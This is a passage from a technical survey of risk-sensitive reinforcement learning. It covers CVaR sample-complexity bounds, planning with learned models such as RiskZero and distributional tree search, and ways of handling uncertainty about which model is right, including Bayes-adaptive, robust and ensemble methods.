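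About 300 trials reduce the probability of missing the event to 5 percent, and 459 reduce it to 1 percent. Detecting a rarer event takes proportionally more trials, but the event also does less harm if its size stays the same. In this example, missing an event of probability p raises the model's CVaR by 51p/0.05, where 51 is the difference between the two payoffs. If p were below about 0.0006, the risky action would be the right choice even for the cautious agent.

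Mortensen and Talebi prove that when an agent cares only about the worst possible return, no number of samples is enough to learn this objective in every process. In their construction, the start state leads with probability p to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, and otherwise to a state that gives no reward. With γ = 0.9, the worst possible return is 9 if p is exactly 1 and 0 if p is any smaller. If p is 0.999999, there is a 99 percent chance that 10,000 samples all lead to the rewarding state, and the agent then cannot tell this case from p = 1. For any number of samples, some p below 1 is close enough to 1 to cause the same difficulty. The proof is for the nested objective, but they note that it extends to the static one.

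*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Deng, Khan and Zou, 2025) nevertheless gives a finite sample requirement for the worst case. With S states and A actions, the agent needs about SA/p_min samples, where p_min is the smallest nonzero transition probability. The two results are compatible because a known p_min rules out the processes used in the impossibility proof. With 10 states, 3 actions and a p_min of 0.01, the requirement is 3,000 samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. In practice, p_min is hard to know before seeing the rare transitions.

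### Why the planner favours overrated policies

Missed events are more dangerous when a planner compares many policies in one estimated model. Suppose there are ten risky actions like the one above, each with its own 100 trials, and the safe action. The probability that at least one risky action has no bad event in its trials is 1 − 0.634¹⁰, or 99 percent. The planner then chooses such an action, whose estimated CVaR is 1 and true CVaR is −9.2. To reduce this probability to 5 percent, the agent needs 525 trials of each risky action, compared with about 300 if there is only one such action.

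The same selection effect occurs without rare events. If ten policies are equally good and the model's errors in their scores are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest score overstates the true value by 1.54 on average. With a hundred policies, it does so by 2.51. The transfer loss is zero because every policy is equally good, so a disappointing result does not by itself prove that the planner chose badly. But when the policies differ, choosing the highest score can favour a policy the model overestimates over one that is truly better.

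Risk aversion adds a separate bias, which appears even with a single policy. In a one-step problem, the model fitted by counting is correct on average over possible samples, and so is its mean reward. But a spectral score is a maximum of expectations, and the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages, so the fitted score is too high on average. With ten trials of the risky action, the model's CVaR at 0.05 is the worst result observed, which averages −3.9, while the true CVaR is −9.2.

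A guarantee for one policy fixed in advance may not hold for a policy chosen using the same data. Even a small process can have tens of thousands of stationary policies to search, and far more that track rewards. Their errors are correlated because they all depend on the same estimated transitions. The coupling bound holds for every policy at once, so it covers whichever one is chosen. Fresh test runs of the chosen policy also avoid the selection bias.

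### Data requirements for static objectives

The simplest way to turn the coupling bound into a data requirement is to estimate every transition distribution accurately. Bastani and colleagues use an inequality that bounds the total variation error after N tries by roughly √(S/N), up to a logarithmic factor. For 10 states and 3 actions, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.001 with 95 percent confidence takes about 41 million tries of each action in each state. With an error of 0.001, the coupling bound still allows a CVaR loss of 3.6.

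Predicting returns takes much less data than this, because many errors in individual transition probabilities cancel out. Rowland, Wenliang and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Distributional Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, study the return distribution of a fixed policy. A generative model here is a simulator of the true environment that returns a sampled next state for any state and action on request. With known rewards between 0 and 1, about

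1/((1 − γ)³w²)

samples per state are enough to bring the Wasserstein error below w in every state. This matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, and the number of states enters only through a logarithm. Learning the whole return distribution to this accuracy is therefore essentially no harder than learning its mean.

For γ = 0.9 and w = 0.1, the formula gives 100,000 samples per state before constants and logarithms. The bound then allows an error of up to 2 in CVaR at level α = 0.05, because it multiplies w by φ(0) = 1/α = 20. Reducing this error to 0.1 through the same bound would take 400 times as much data, because the number of samples needed for a given CVaR error grows as 1/α². Rowland and colleagues extend their result to learned policies that are near-optimal for the mean, but not to a search over reward-tracking policies for the best CVaR.

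Results on regret, the total loss during learning, do cover that search. The agent collects its own data over K runs. Bastani and colleagues proved the first such bounds for static spectral measures. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, improved them for CVaR and added lower bounds that no algorithm can beat. Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, removed a restrictive assumption from their best result. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the leading terms are:

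| Source | Static objective | Regret after K runs of T steps |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | any bounded spectrum | φ(0)√(TS³AK) |
| Wang and colleagues | CVaR | √(SAK)/α |
| Wang and colleagues | CVaR, if return densities stay above a positive minimum | √(SAK/α) |
| Chen | CVaR | √(SAK/α) |
| Wang and colleagues, lower bound | CVaR | √(SAK/α) |

Dividing the regret by K gives the average transfer loss of the agent's policies. The best bound guarantees that this average falls below η after on the order of SA/(αη²) runs. When learning stops, the agent can draw one of its policies at random and use it for all later runs. It should not redraw before each run, because that creates a mixture of policies, which can score below the average of their scores.

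The hard case used to prove the lower bound shows why the amount of data required grows as 1/α. Suppose one action returns 0 in 5 percent of runs and 1 otherwise, and another returns 0 in only 4.5 percent. Their CVaRs at 0.05 are 0 and 0.1. To tell the two actions apart, the agent needs on the order of 0.05/0.005² = 2,000 trials, whereas detecting a gap of 0.1 between two means takes on the order of 100 trials.

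The requirement does not grow as 1/α², because the shortfall that determines CVaR is usually zero. Chen gives a short argument. When rewards are non-negative, a starting target of 0 has a CVaR objective of 0, so the target b that the algorithm chooses must have an estimated objective, b − (mean shortfall)/α, of at least 0. The estimated mean shortfall is then at most αb, which is at most α. A quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance no larger than its mean, so the variance of the shortfall is about α or less. Wang and colleagues reached the same conclusion only by assuming a minimum density, an assumption that excluded returns with only a few possible values.

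These formulas describe growth rates, so a designer can't use them to estimate how much data is needed. For 10 states, 3 actions, α = 0.05 and a target loss of 0.1, the leading term alone gives 60,000 runs. Chen's full bound has other terms, and for runs of 10 steps they stay larger than the leading term until the number of runs reaches about 3.6 billion.

The regret algorithms also differ from a planner with a fixed dataset in being optimistic. They adjust the estimated model in the agent's favour wherever data is scarce, so that the agent tries uncertain actions. Bastani and colleagues tested this in 2022 on a frozen lake, a grid on which the agent can slip into holes. For CVaR at 0.33, the best of four paths gives a reward of 4 and succeeds 81 percent of the time. The optimistic agent settled on a policy within 40 runs, whereas an agent that always followed the best policy in its unadjusted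 model did not converge. Optimism works here because the agent soon tests any path it overrates, which a planner with a fixed dataset cannot do.

### Data requirements for nested objectives

*Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2023) distinguishes Bastani and colleagues' static objective from the nested ones that it studies. For nested CVaR, a generative model makes an enormous difference. Deng and colleagues show that, with one, an agent can fit a model by counting and plan in it with a loss of at most η, using about

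SA/((1 − γ)⁴α²η²)

samples in total. They also prove a lower bound that grows as 1/α instead of 1/α², so a gap remains for small α. If α is at least γ, the requirement falls to SA/((1 − γ)³η²), the same as for the mean.

Without a generative model, an agent has to reach a state before it can learn about it. For this setting, Deng and colleagues quote a lower bound by Du and colleagues that grows as (1/α) to the power 1/(1 − γ) − 1. At γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, this factor is 20⁹, or about 500 billion. Nested CVaR can put great weight on states that the agent reaches only after a long series of unlucky steps. An agent acting in the environment almost never visits those states, whereas a generative model can be queried there directly.

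Mortensen and Talebi state that the number of samples needed for nested CVaR scales as 1/α², based on a lower bound proportional to (1 − α²)/α². That bound cannot hold for very small α. As in the static case, the shortfall below the α-quantile is zero in all but a fraction α of draws, so N samples estimate one CVaR to within about 1/√(αN) times the range of values. The nested recursion multiplies such errors by at most γ/(1 − γ). For small η, about 1/((1 − γ)⁴αη²) samples per state and action are therefore enough to learn the optimal values to within η, apart from logarithmic factors. Learning a near-optimal policy increases this number by at most a factor of order 1/(1 − γ)². For a fixed γ and a small enough α, both sample counts are below the claimed lower bound. Replacing 1 − α² with α(1 − α) in that bound would remove the conflict.

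Exponential utility, which is not a spectral measure, requires far more data when returns can be large. For the static version, Essakine and Vernade (2026) prove in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* that the number of runs must grow as e^(βG), where β is the size of the risk coefficient and G is the largest achievable return. They give an algorithm that matches this growth. For the nested version, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives upper bounds with the same exponential dependence on 1/(1 − γ) as the known lower bound, e^(β/(1 − γ)).

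With β = 1 and G = 10, the exponential factor is about 22,000, compared with 1/α = 20 in the best static bound for CVaR at 0.05. Exponential utility weights a run that returns 0 about 22,000 times as heavily as a run that returns 10, so disasters with a probability of around 1 in 22,000 can determine which policy is best. CVaR at 0.05 multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most 20, however large the returns are.

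## Planning with learned models in practice

The data requirements above apply to models that estimate every transition separately. In larger problems the model is usually a neural network, and there are two main ways to plan with it. A designer can use it to generate extra experience for training a policy, or the agent can search through its predictions each time it acts. Either way, the model must preserve the spread of outcomes for a spectral objective, and some common training losses tend to remove it.

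### Training a policy on simulated experience

The simplest approach adds a model to an existing model-free learner. Kastner and colleagues require the learner to store past transitions in a replay buffer and to estimate statistics of the return from each state. Two standard distributional methods qualify: C51, which estimates the probabilities of a fixed set of return values, and QR-DQN, which estimates quantiles. Training repeats four steps:

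1. The agent acts in the true environment and stores the state x, the action a, the reward and the next state x′.
2. The learner updates its estimates s of the return statistics under the current policy.
3. The model predicts a next state x̃′ from x and a, and its parameters move so as to lower the average of (s(x′) − s(x̃′))².
4. The learner improves the policy on a mixture of stored and simulated transitions.

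The loss in step 3 does not distinguish between next states that have the same statistics, such as two equally good rooms. It also covers only the current policy, whereas the theorems about matching statistics require the match to hold for every stationary policy. For small problems, Kastner and colleagues use a stricter loss, which extends the k-step loss for value equivalence, described earlier, to the chosen statistics of a large sample of policies.

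In 2023 they tested the stricter loss in three gridworlds, training 20 models of each type per world. The gridworlds were the four-room world with risky squares described earlier, a walk along a cliff where a third of moves go in a random direction, and a frozen lake where only a third of moves go the intended way. Planning for CVaR went better in models that matched two moments than in value-equivalent ones. Their theorem doesn't cover planning for CVaR in two-moment models, and they leave open how well these models work for other risk measures outside the theorem.

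Kastner and colleagues also tested the sampled loss from step 3 on option trading. The agent sees a share price and the time left, and decides when to exercise an option to buy. They trained it on simulated prices and tested it on real prices of ten large American companies from 2016 to 2019. They trained policies for ten CVaR levels, with 10,000 interactions and ten random seeds for each. Adding the statistic-matching model to Lim and Malik's learner improved CVaR significantly at all levels below about 0.8. Extra simulated experience can't fully explain the improvement, because the value-equivalent model described earlier performed poorly.

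They also added two and then six irrelevant dimensions to the state. The lead over a maximum-likelihood model grew with the number of irrelevant dimensions, as one would expect if maximum likelihood uses capacity to predict them.

### A loss that is lowest when the model omits the disaster

In random environments, the sampled loss shares the flaw of MuZero's loss described earlier: it can favour a model with too little randomness. Suppose an action leads to a good state 90 percent of the time and to a disaster 10 percent of the time, and the model predicts the disaster with probability q. The loss is zero when the real and predicted states agree, and a fixed amount when they differ. The model's draw is independent of the real outcome, so the two differ with probability

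0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q.

With q = 0.1, the correct model has a loss of 0.18 times the fixed amount, compared with 0.10 times for a model that never predicts the disaster. Making the disaster worse multiplies both losses equally, so the wrong model still has the lower loss. The stricter loss for small problems avoids this flaw because it averages over the model's transitions before comparing.

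Voelcker and colleagues traced the flaw to one term of the loss. Apart from a constant, the expected loss is the squared gap between the true and predicted average values, plus the variance of the values across the model's predictions. That variance can be estimated by drawing several next states from the model, and then subtracted. With two draws, x̃₁ and x̃₂, the corrected loss is simply the product of the two errors:

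(s(x′) − s(x̃₁)) × (s(x′) − s(x̃₂)).

In the example, its average is lowest at q = 0.1, as it should be. With k draws, the amount to subtract is the sum of squared deviations from the average prediction, divided by k(k − 1). The formula in the paper divides by k instead. This gives the same result for two draws but subtracts too much when there are more, so it would reward a model for having too much spread.

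MuZero uses its loss to train values as well as the model, which causes a separate problem. Suppose an action leads to states worth 0 and 10 with equal probability, and the model predicts these probabilities correctly. Half the time, the training step pairs a predicted state with the target from the other state, so both states end up with a value of 5. Voelcker and colleagues recommend using the corrected loss only for the model and learning the values by a standard method that compares each state with its own target.

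On 1,000 small random decision processes, the corrected loss gave the lowest errors in value, except where the transitions were nearly deterministic. On simulated robots, correcting the MuZero-style loss clearly helped a humanoid and made less difference for a dog. These experiments measured average values and returns, so they don't show how much the correction helps in the tail.

### What a deterministic model leaves out

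Most MuZero-style systems avoid the variance problem by using a deterministic model, which predicts a single next hidden state for each action. Voelcker and colleagues prove that this can be enough for average returns. If an action leads to states worth 0 or 10 with equal probability, and values vary continuously over a connected set of states, then some state is worth exactly 5, and the model can predict that state.

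The argument fails when the model must match two statistics. Suppose each state gives a deterministic return v between 0 and 10, so its first two moments are v and v². The true action's return has a mean of 5 and a second moment of 50. A state with v = 5 matches the mean but has a second moment of only 25, so a deterministic model, which leads to a single state, cannot match both.

Matching quantiles at the next state would not reveal the error. Every quantile is 0 in one of the true next states and 10 in the other, so each averages 5. A model whose next state has a guaranteed return of 5 matches these averages, even under the corrected loss. A designer who starts from QR-DQN should convert its quantiles into statistics that average correctly over next states, such as moments or expected shortfalls below a range of targets. The probabilities in C51 already average correctly.

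### RiskZero

RiskZero also predicts a single next hidden state, but it represents randomness in the rewards. Its network has six outputs:

- a hidden state that summarizes past observations and actions
- the next hidden state after each action
- the distribution of the next reward
- the distribution of the return from a hidden state onward
- the distribution of the discounted reward collected so far
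- a probability for each action, which guides the search.

Ordinary MuZero has no counterpart to the distribution of collected reward. RiskZero needs it to score whole runs from the start. One round of its search works as follows:

1. Draw D samples of the reward collected so far.
2. Follow promising actions through the tree, drawing D samples of the reward at each step, until the search reaches a new hidden state.
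3. Draw D samples of the remaining return from that state.
4. Add the first sample from each step, with the appropriate discounts, then the second from each, and so on. This gives D total returns.
5. Sort the totals, average them with the risk measure's weights, and use the result to update the score of every action on the path.

The two-stage gamble shows why the reward already collected matters. A coin gives −4 or 0, both results lead to the same state, and the agent then chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble on +3 or −1. With CVaR at 0.5 and four samples, declining gives totals of −4, −4, 0 and 0, which score −4. Gambling gives −5, −1, −1 and 3, which score −3. The search therefore chooses the gamble, which is the best stationary policy. An agent that looked only at future rewards would compare −1 with 0 and decline.

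The calculation is sound here because the agent can't see how the coin landed. If −4 and 0 led to visibly different states, the agent would know in each how much reward it had collected. Adding a known amount to every total doesn't change which action scores higher, so the re-evaluation problem would recur, and the agent would decline both times and get −4, although −3 is available.

RiskZero focuses on deterministic transitions, which keeps a risk score calculated halfway through a run from differing from the score at the start. If the policy is also deterministic, every run passes through the same states and only the rewards vary, so the two scores are the same. Random transitions would need a different model and a policy that can respond to past rewards.

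Yassin and Wen prove that RiskZero converges to an optimal stationary policy, assuming the agent keeps visiting every history with positive probability. The proof doesn't cover reward-tracking policies, which can do better. In tests that included learning from pixels and larger combinatorial tasks, RiskZero consistently outperformed leading risk-sensitive baselines and learned from less data. These results support using RiskZero for problems with random rewards, but not for those with random state transitions.

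Computing time also limits the search. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* points out that AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, can fail to improve its policy if the search leaves some of the first actions untried. It proposes sampling the actions without replacement, so that no simulation repeats a choice unnecessarily. RiskZero adopts this scheme, which needed less data and fewer return samples than the older search rules. D still has to be large enough for the chosen risk level, because with 20 samples, CVaR at 0.05 is just the lowest sampled return.

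### Tree search with a given simulator

Trinh and colleagues' distributional tree search needs a simulator that supplies a reward and a next state on request. It doesn't learn a model, though they list learned dynamics as future work. A designer could replace the simulator with a learned model, but the model's errors would then add to the search error.

The method stores a distribution of returns for each action it has tried in each state, whereas an ordinary tree search stores only the mean. It can therefore calculate each action's CVaR.

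To choose an action during a simulation, the search randomly perturbs the probabilities in each action's stored return distribution, with larger perturbations for actions it has tried less often. It computes the CVaR of each perturbed distribution and adds a bonus proportional to N^(1/4)/n^(1/2), where N counts visits to the state and n counts trials of the action. An action with 100 trials gets five times the bonus of one with 2,500. The search tries the action with the highest total and then updates the stored returns.

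The two versions are CATSO, which rounds returns to a fixed grid, and PATSO, which stores the returns themselves and merges the two closest values when memory runs out. For example, PATSO would replace one return of −10 and three of −8 with four of −8.5. Merging preserves the mean but can only raise CVaR, so it makes risky actions look safer.

Each state passes a single number up the tree, the average of its actions' CVaRs weighted by how often the search has tried each action. This average converges to the nested CVaR value as the search concentrates on the best action. The search therefore optimizes nested CVaR, which can favor a different action than static CVaR does, as in the two-stage gamble with an option to leave.

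The experiments nevertheless scored the methods by static CVaR. Each of the five problems had a safe option and a risky one with a good mean return but a bad tail. The new methods had better tail returns and fewer catastrophes than ordinary tree searches. But all the competing methods optimized the mean, so the comparison doesn't show whether the new methods plan for risk better than RiskZero or a search that optimizes static CVaR.

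Exponential utility is easier to combine with tree search because it has an exact recursion. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues, 2026) proves that its search algorithm converges to the optimal value for this objective.

A tree search for static CVaR could use the earlier method of fixing a starting target and minimizing the expected shortfall below it, then repeat this for other targets. An ordinary search can do this if the tree has separate branches for different rewards, because the collected reward and discount are then known at every node. Repeating the search multiplies the computing time by the number of targets, and the agent has to remember the chosen target when it searches again after its first action.

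### Models that keep several possible futures

All of these planners depend on what the model predicts. If training minimizes the squared error of a single prediction, the best prediction is the average of the possible futures. *MDN-VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) gives the example of a robot that may pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, where the average route goes straight through the obstacle. Averaging can therefore make the model predict a disaster that would never happen, or miss one that could.

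Many MuZero-style systems include a loss that trains the model to predict the average next hidden state. Voelcker and colleagues note that the value of this average state equals the average value of the possible next states only if value is a linear function of the hidden state, plus a constant. Even then, the prediction doesn't capture the spread of possible next states.

Huang's model instead predicts a mixture of several normal distributions over the next hidden state. Each component has a probability, a centre and a spread of its own. Mixture models of this kind are not new, and a well-known world model used one in 2018. To see what they add, take an action that returns 10 in 95 percent of cases and −20 in the other 5 percent, and compare three ways to represent its return:

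| Representation | Mean | CVaR at 0.25 | CVaR at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate outcomes (correct) | 8.5 | 4 | −20 |
| One normal distribution with the correct mean and variance | 8.5 | 0.2 | −5.0 |
| The average alone | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The single normal distribution is too pessimistic at level 0.25 and far too optimistic at level 0.05. Only the two-outcome representation is right at both levels.

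A model also has to capture how outcomes at different times depend on each other. Suppose road conditions are good or bad with equal probability and stay that way for four steps, with a reward of +1 or −1 at each step. The return is 4 or −4, and its CVaR at 0.5 is −4. A model that redraws the conditions independently at every step predicts each reward's distribution correctly, but its CVaR for the return is only −1.5. RiskZero samples each reward separately, so it would have the same weakness if one hidden cause affected several rewards.

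Huang addresses this by drawing one component for the whole predicted stretch, so a run that begins on the bad road stays there. These predictions take a fixed sequence of actions as input, so they can be used to score a plan but not a policy that reacts to new observations. For such a policy, the planner has to apply the one-step model repeatedly. Huang therefore adds a training term that penalizes differences between the distribution predicted directly for a later step and the one obtained by repeating the one-step model. The two distributions can agree and still both be wrong, for example if they lack the same rare outcome.

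In Huang's experiments, the model closely recovered known branching distributions, and planning with the full mixture led to substantially better decisions than planning with its mean. The paper gives no guarantee for a spectral objective, but its training suits one better than the uncorrected sampled loss does, because it maximizes the likelihood of the observed futures. In the disaster example, a model that gives the disaster probability zero has the lowest sampled loss but a log-likelihood of negative infinity once the disaster occurs. However, maximizing likelihood also makes the model use capacity on details that don't affect the return.

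A planner should not discard components just because they are improbable. Huang measures how many components a prediction effectively uses, and a prediction with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 effectively uses only about 1.1 components. If the last component is a crash with a return of −100 and the others return 1, CVaR at 0.05 is −19.2, compared with 1 without the crash.

### Choosing a method

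A designer who has a working distributional learner and little data can add simulated transitions, preferably with the corrected loss. RiskZero is the natural choice when actions have predictable effects on the state but uncertain rewards. If chance determines the next state, the model needs to predict several possible futures, and the planner needs to track the reward or the remaining target. The tree search of Trinh and colleagues suits a designer who has a reliable simulator and wants nested CVaR.

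| Method | What the model must represent | Objective | Guarantee | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated transitions (Kastner and colleagues) | Chosen return statistics at the next state | That of the model-free learner; CVaR in the tests | Optimal stationary policy if the statistics determine the risk measure and match for every stationary policy | The sampled loss removes rare outcomes |
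| Corrected value loss (Voelcker and colleagues) | Average value of the next states | Mean return | The loss is lowest for models with correct average values | The model can still have the wrong spread |
| RiskZero (Yassin and Wen) | Next hidden state, and distributions of past, next and remaining rewards | Static coherent risk measures | Convergence to an optimal stationary policy | Random transitions bring back the re-evaluation problem |
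| CATSO and PATSO (Trinh and colleagues) | Every transition and reward, through a given simulator | Nested CVaR | Error of order 1/√n after n simulations, plus rounding or merging error | The chosen action can be poor for static CVaR |
| Mixture world model (Huang) | Several futures, with their probabilities and spreads | Depends on the planner | None for the resulting policy | A rare future is missing, or capacity goes to irrelevant details |

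## Planning when it is unclear which model is right

All of these methods plan in a single model. But the same data usually fit several models, and the best policy can differ between them. Researchers call uncertainty about the true probabilities epistemic, and the randomness that would remain if they were known aleatoric. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) illustrates the difference with an automated taxi. How busy each road is that day is unknown in the morning, but the taxi collects information about it while driving. Traffic lights and pedestrians still cause random delays, however much information it has collected.

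A spectral risk measure applied to one fitted model accounts only for the randomness within that model. If the model predicts a return of 2 with certainty, the measure equals 2 under every spectrum, whether the model was fitted to ten observations or ten million.

### Ways to combine two models

Suppose two models are equally probable. Policy X returns 2 for certain in model 1 and −2 for certain in model 2, so its CVaRs at level 0.75 are 2 and −2. Averaging them gives 0. A second option is to pool the outcomes into one return distribution, with −2 and 2 equally likely. The worst three quarters then contain all of the probability on −2 and half of that on 2, which gives

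(½ × (−2) + ¼ × 2) / ¾ = −0.67.

A third option is to take the worst model's score, −2. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a fourth, which applies CVaR to the models' expected returns. The table adds two policies whose return distributions are the same in both models. Y returns 2 or −2 with equal probability, and Z always returns −0.5.

| Policy | Average of the CVaRs | CVaR of pooled returns | Worst model's CVaR | CVaR of expected returns |
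|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | −0.67 | −2 | −0.67 |
| Y | −0.67 | −0.67 | −0.67 | 0 |
| Z | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Best choice | X | Z | Z | Y |

Averaging the CVaRs makes the agent averse to randomness within each model but neutral to uncertainty about which model is right. This suits a designer who will run the policy at many sites, each with its own true model, and who scores each site separately. Averaging also minimizes the average transfer loss, because the best achievable score in each model is fixed. X loses nothing in model 1 and 1.5 in model 2, an average of 0.75. Z loses 2.5 in model 1 and nothing in model 2, an average of 1.25. A planner that hedges against uncertainty about the model can therefore have a larger average transfer loss than one that doesn't.

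Pooling suits a single run when a bad result matters regardless of its cause. It requires credible probabilities for the models. CVaR can raise a model's probability by a factor of at most 1/α, so at α = 0.05 a model with probability 0.001 gets a weight of at most 0.02.

Judging each policy by its worst score across the candidate models requires a list of models but no probabilities. If the true model is on the list, the policy's true score is at least as high as its worst score. However, one far-fetched candidate can determine which policy is chosen.

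CVaR of the expected returns suits a policy that will run many times in the same environment. Over 100 runs, the average return of Y has a standard deviation of 0.2 and a CVaR of about −0.08. Every run shares the same true model, so the average return of X is still 2 or −2 and its CVaR stays at −0.67. Pooling the returns of a single run gives X and Y the same score despite this difference.

The pooled score cannot exceed the average of the models' scores, for the same reason that choosing between two policies by coin toss cannot score higher than their average. It can even fall below the worst model's score. At level 0.5, suppose one model always returns 0, and the other returns −1 or 1 with probability ¼ each and 10 otherwise. Both models have a CVaR of 0. The worst half of the pooled returns contains the −1 from the second model and zeros from the first, so the pooled CVaR is −0.25.

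### Learning which model is right

An agent can often learn more about the model during a run. Suppose two models are equally likely, and the agent may place up to three bets, each of which pays 2 in model 1 and −2 in model 2, without discounting. Never betting returns 0. Always betting returns 6 or −6, for a pooled CVaR of −2 at level 0.75. Stopping after a loss returns 6 or −2, for a pooled CVaR of 0.67. The best plan is therefore to bet once, which reveals the model, and continue only after a win.

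A planner that first averages the two models into one misses this. In the averaged model, each bet is an independent fair coin flip. No betting policy has a mean above 0, so the planner never bets. It also underestimates the risk of always betting, scoring it −1.33 instead of −2, because independent flips rarely all land the same way.

Rigter and colleagues avoid both errors by planning in a Bayes-adaptive process, whose state combines the original process's current state with the whole history. At each step, the agent uses Bayes' rule to reweight the models by how well they predicted the history, then averages their transition probabilities with the new weights. This gives an ordinary decision process with a very large state space, and its return distribution is the pooled one. Because the state contains the history, policies can depend on past rewards and on what the agent has learned.

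Rigter and colleagues prove that CVaR in this process equals the worst-case mean when an adversary divides one budget between the two kinds of uncertainty. The adversary can multiply the probability of a model, and then the probabilities of transitions within it, as long as the product of these multipliers along any run is at most 1/α. At α = 0.05 the limit is 20, so an adversary that makes a bad model four times as likely can make a bad run in that model up to five times as likely.

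Their solution method is less reliable. It searches a game tree in which the agent sees how much of the adversary's budget remains, extending the risk-level formula of Chow and colleagues. A known decision process is the special case with one model, so the 2023 counterexample by Hau and colleagues applies, and the calculated value can be too high. Hau and colleagues add that the loss from the chosen action has no upper bound. The result about the divided budget still holds because it concerns a fixed policy.

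Searching over targets offers a way to fix this, because it involves no adversary. It would also remove a limitation that Rigter and colleagues list. Their method must compute updated probabilities at every node to determine what the adversary may do, whereas ordinary Bayes-adaptive tree search can draw one model at the start of each simulation and keep it throughout.

### Results with an unknown model

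In 2021, Rigter and colleagues tested their search on a betting game and a driving task. In the betting game, the agent starts with 10 and can bet up to 10 in each of six rounds. In the driving task, it doesn't know how long each type of road takes. They compared it with a planner that used the averaged model, and drew a new true model from the prior for each of 2,000 test runs:

| Task and CVaR level | Bayes-adaptive search: CVaR | Mean | Averaged model: CVaR | Mean |
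|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting, 0.03 | 9.98 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 15.72 |
| Betting, 0.2 | 20.09 | 46.84 | 19.33 | 39.86 |
| Driving, 0.03 | 23.51 | 29.56 | 20.65 | 30.13 |
| Driving, 0.2 | 27.76 | 38.33 | 20.42 | 36.64 |

The prior in the betting game explains the first row. Under this prior, the first bet has a 9 percent chance of losing. A loss suggests that the odds are bad, so the chance of losing the next bet rises to 55 percent. The probability of two losses in a row is therefore 5 percent. Under the averaged model, this probability is only 0.8 percent, so the planner using that model kept betting and lost everything in the worst 3 percent of runs.

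The search's score of 9.98 is almost the best possible. Three losses in a row have a probability of 3.5 percent, and after them every bet has a negative mean, so no policy can have a CVaR at 0.03 above 10. The evidence at level 0.2 is weaker. The search scored close to a slower exact-style method, but that method uses the same faulty formula. The standard errors are also about 1, so the search's lead over the averaged model could be chance. The driving results at 0.2 are clearer, with standard errors below 0.5. All four comparisons took their test models from the prior, so they assume that the prior is right.

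### Planning against the worst model

In a robust decision process, the designer specifies a set of possible transition distributions without giving them probabilities. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and Their Connection to Risk Measures*, treat this as a game in which the agent chooses an action and an opponent called nature then chooses a distribution from the set. They minimize costs. For rewards over a fixed number of steps, their recursion becomes

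Vₜ(s) = max over a of min over Q of E_Q[R + Vₜ₊₁(S′)].

There is some evidence that people take the worst-case attitude. In Daniel Ellsberg's experiment, people tended to prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds.

The agent's payoff depends on whether nature chooses the model before or after the agent acts. Suppose a left action pays 2 in model 1 and −2 in model 2, and a right action pays the reverse. If nature chooses second, the agent gets −2. If nature chose first and the agent saw the choice, the agent would get 2. Tossing a coin doesn't help when nature chooses second, because nature responds to the action the agent actually takes. This is why Bäuerle and Glauner, under continuity and compactness conditions, find optimal deterministic policies for both players, whereas classical zero-sum games usually require randomization.

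The recursion also lets the model change at every step, a property known as rectangularity. If the agent takes the left action once and the right action once, its total is 0 in either model. But if the model can change between the two steps, the worst-case total is −4, so the planner would rather accept a certain −3. Rectangularity makes a Bellman equation possible, but it removes any benefit from learning which model is right. Other researchers instead fit a confidence region, which need not be rectangular, to the observed histories and plan for the worst model in it.

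In robust planning, if the true probabilities can be at most 1/α times the model's, the worst-case value equals the nested CVaR. Bäuerle and Glauner prove more generally that, for suitable sets of probabilities, solving the robust problem means optimizing a coherent risk measure. A risk-neutral agent that doubts its model can therefore follow the same policy as a risk-averse agent that trusts it.

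A single risk level can't fully protect against both problems, but a designer can lower it to allow for model error. If no run is more than k times as likely in the true environment as in the model, then the true CVaR at level α is at least the model's CVaR at level α/k. Suppose a policy loses 50 with a probability of 1 percent in the model and 2 percent in the true environment, and otherwise gains 1. Its true CVaR at level 0.05 is −19.4, the same as the model's CVaR at level 0.025. k can grow exponentially with the number of steps in a run, because errors in the transition probabilities multiply.

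This protection doesn't extend to events that the model omits. Bäuerle and Glauner likewise require every distribution in the set to give probability zero to any event that has probability zero under the reference distribution. A designer who knows that a disaster is possible therefore has to include it in the reference distribution. After 100 tries without a disaster, a disaster probability of up to 3 percent is still plausible at 95 percent confidence. If the disaster gives a reward of −50 and the action otherwise gives 1, the action's worst-case mean is −0.53, and even a risk-neutral robust planner prefers a certain reward of 0.4.

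### Ensembles for fixed datasets

Exact Bayesian updating is usually impractical for neural networks. A common substitute is an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same data. Their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ elsewhere. This disagreement is useful in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent has a fixed dataset and can't test its policy during training. In this setting, a planner's bias towards overrated policies can lead it to choose actions that the data barely cover.

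Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, use risk aversion to discourage this. Their algorithm, 1R2R, generates simulated experience as follows:

1. Start from a state in the dataset and choose an action with the current policy.
2. Draw several possible next states from the pooled predictions of the ensemble.
3. Reweight them towards low values, as nested CVaR prescribes, and continue from one of them.
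4. Train the policy on the simulated steps together with the real data.

In a one-step example, a risk-neutral planner chose an action outside the data. A planner using CVaR at 0.1 chose an action within the data, but not the one with the highest mean, because that one's outcomes varied too much.

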